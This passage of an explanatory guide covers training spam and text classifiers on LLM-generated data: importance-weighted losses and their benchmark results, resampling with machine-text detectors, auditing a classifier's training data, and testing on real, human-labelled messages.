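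The formula comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate averages over one distribution using samples from another. Averaging over generated texts with these weights gives

Σ Q(x) Σ P(y|x) × loss

The weights correct the distribution of the labels, but the texts still follow Q(x). Kuo and colleagues assume that good prompts make Q(x) close to P(x), which is often untrue. In the imaginary spam data, 95% of the messages were about fake prizes. If all of these are labeled correctly, both models will give their labels probabilities near 1, so the weights will also be near 1 and these messages will still dominate.

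Even so, the weights helped on all three tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the texts, with eight real examples in each prompt, and the classifiers were BERT models. Macro-F1 on real test sets, in percent, was:

| Training data and method | Financial sentiment | Tweet irony | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set | 75.3 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| Generated, unweighted | 74.0 | 76.8 | 65.5 |
| Generated, SunGen | 76.9 | 75.1 | 66.1 |
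| Generated, IMP-Loss | 79.4 | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| Generated, DIMP-Loss | 79.5 | 78.1 | 70.0 |
| Large real set | 82.7 | 68.4 | 77.7 |

IMP-Loss added about five points on each task. It helped on irony even though the quality checker was a poor classifier. SunGen changed the scores by +2.9, −1.7 and +0.6 points, so its large gains with GPT2-XL may not carry over to better generators.

The main experiments don't include an obvious baseline, a classifier trained on both the small real set and the unweighted generated texts. In earlier experiments, adding a hundred real examples could raise F1 by several points, so adding the real set to the training data may provide some of the same benefit as these weights.

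*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) describes a newer method that evaluates generated examples while the model trains, using gradients from real training data. The method improved accuracy in image classification and LLM fine-tuning with fewer generated examples, and it doesn't need a separate verifier.

### Text of unknown origin

All of these methods assume that the operator knows which examples an LLM wrote, but messages collected from the internet may mix human and LLM text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, deal with such mixtures by training a detector and resampling the data to favour text that seems human-written.

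Their detector is a fine-tuned ModernBERT. It was right 94.8% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86.1% of the time on new subjects and text from GPT-4, which it had not seen in training. If it gives text i a score qᵢ for being machine-written, the chance of drawing that text is proportional to

(1 − qᵢ)^b

where b is now a setting of at least 1 that makes the preference for human text stronger. With b = 2, for instance, a text scoring 0.2 would be 64 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.9. The researchers drew one and a half times as many texts as the original pool held, and used no text more than ten times.

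One study of resampling trained GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two small language models, for nine rounds on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the models' own output. Training on the whole mixture made the models worse from round to round, and resampling prevented this decline. Final perplexity was 1% to 7% lower with resampling than without it in 11 of the 12 setups, and 26% lower in the other.

When half the pool was human-written, resampling worked better than training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen generated text is useful. But with resampling, the models also trained on more text in each round, which may explain part of the gain.

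None of these models was a classifier. In a spam dataset where an LLM wrote most of the spam but few of the ordinary messages, favouring human text would remove most of the spam. Resampling within each class would avoid that, but it would not correct wrong labels, because the detector estimates only whether a human or an LLM wrote a text.

Detectors can also mistake repetitive human writing for generated text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores text by its variety of words, its share of rare phrases, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. Its threshold should have flagged 5% of clean documents, but it flagged 21% of the legal, medical and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold with 100 separate clean documents reduced false alarms to between 4% and 7%. Most of these clean documents came from templates, so the rates for real documents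 could differ.

Myakala and colleagues tested the score on generators from model families they had kept out of the scoring. It ranked a generated document above a human one 82% to 96% of the time, but each test used only 12 generated and 12 human documents.

They also tried removing suspicious text from a collection that was 70% generated. Removing 60% of the collection did not change how many facts a model learned, because the generated text had done no measurable harm. Removing 75% deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell by 25 points. Anyone filtering a dataset this way needs to know roughly how much of it is generated before deciding how much to remove.

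### Auditing a finished classifier

A company that buys a spam filter may not see its training data. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an auditor can tell from the filter's answers whether an LLM wrote some of that data. A classifier trained on generated text tends to be more confident about other generated text. The auditor trains 20 reference classifiers, ten on real data only and ten on data that includes generated text, and finds the confidence level that best separates the two groups. The auditor then gives the unknown classifier 200 generated texts and compares its average confidence with that level.

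On movie reviews, news topics and spam emails, this audit was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the auditor sent real texts instead, accuracy was 93.2% if the training data was all generated, but only 67.5% if it mixed real texts with texts from one LLM. An auditor with full access to the model could reach 94.4% by using optimised inputs.

An error rate of 13% is a problem when few classifiers use generated data. If one in ten does, and the audit has the same error rate for both kinds of classifier, 58% of the classifiers it flags were trained only on real text.

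Even a correct audit result is little evidence of a classifier's quality. Wu and colleagues made sure that their classifiers trained on generated text were about as accurate as the others, partly by giving the LLM movie outlines or real texts to rewrite. The audit detected where the data came from even though the generated text had barely reduced accuracy. To find out whether a filter works, a buyer has to test it on real messages.

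### Testing on real messages

The same is true for an operator who has used any of these methods, because generated test messages and LLM-written labels can share the flaws of the training data. The test messages should therefore come from the stream the filter will sort, and people should label them. The operator should also not use them in prompts, to train the verifier or to calculate weights. An operator who compares many filter settings should use a second set of real messages to choose between them, or the final score will be too optimistic.

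A random sample may contain too few rare cases. In the running example, 13% of messages are spam and a tenth of the spam comes from false friends, so 1,000 random messages would include about 13 of these scams. If the filter catches four of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 13% to 58%. Finding 100 such scams by random sampling would mean labelling about 7,700 messages.

Finding rare cases takes less work if the operator looks for them deliberately, for example in users' complaints. The operator can then score them separately, since adding them to the random sample without adjustment would distort the overall score. To calculate that score, the operator can multiply the recall for each type by its real share of spam and add the results, as in the earlier calculation that gave 81%. Complaints are also biased, because they include only the scams that somebody noticed.

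The operator should score each class, and groups within each class, separately to catch problems such as blocked delivery notices or more false alarms in one language than another. Accuracy alone may not reveal these problems, just as it did not reveal the growing gender gap in the biography experiment.

To test whether filtering helped, the operator can train the classifier several times each on real examples alone, on real examples plus all the generated ones, and on real examples plus only those generated ones that passed the filter. If the classifier trained on filtered data catches more fake-prize messages but fewer false-friend messages, the verifier may be rejecting unusual messages. Reading a sample of its rejections should show whether it is.
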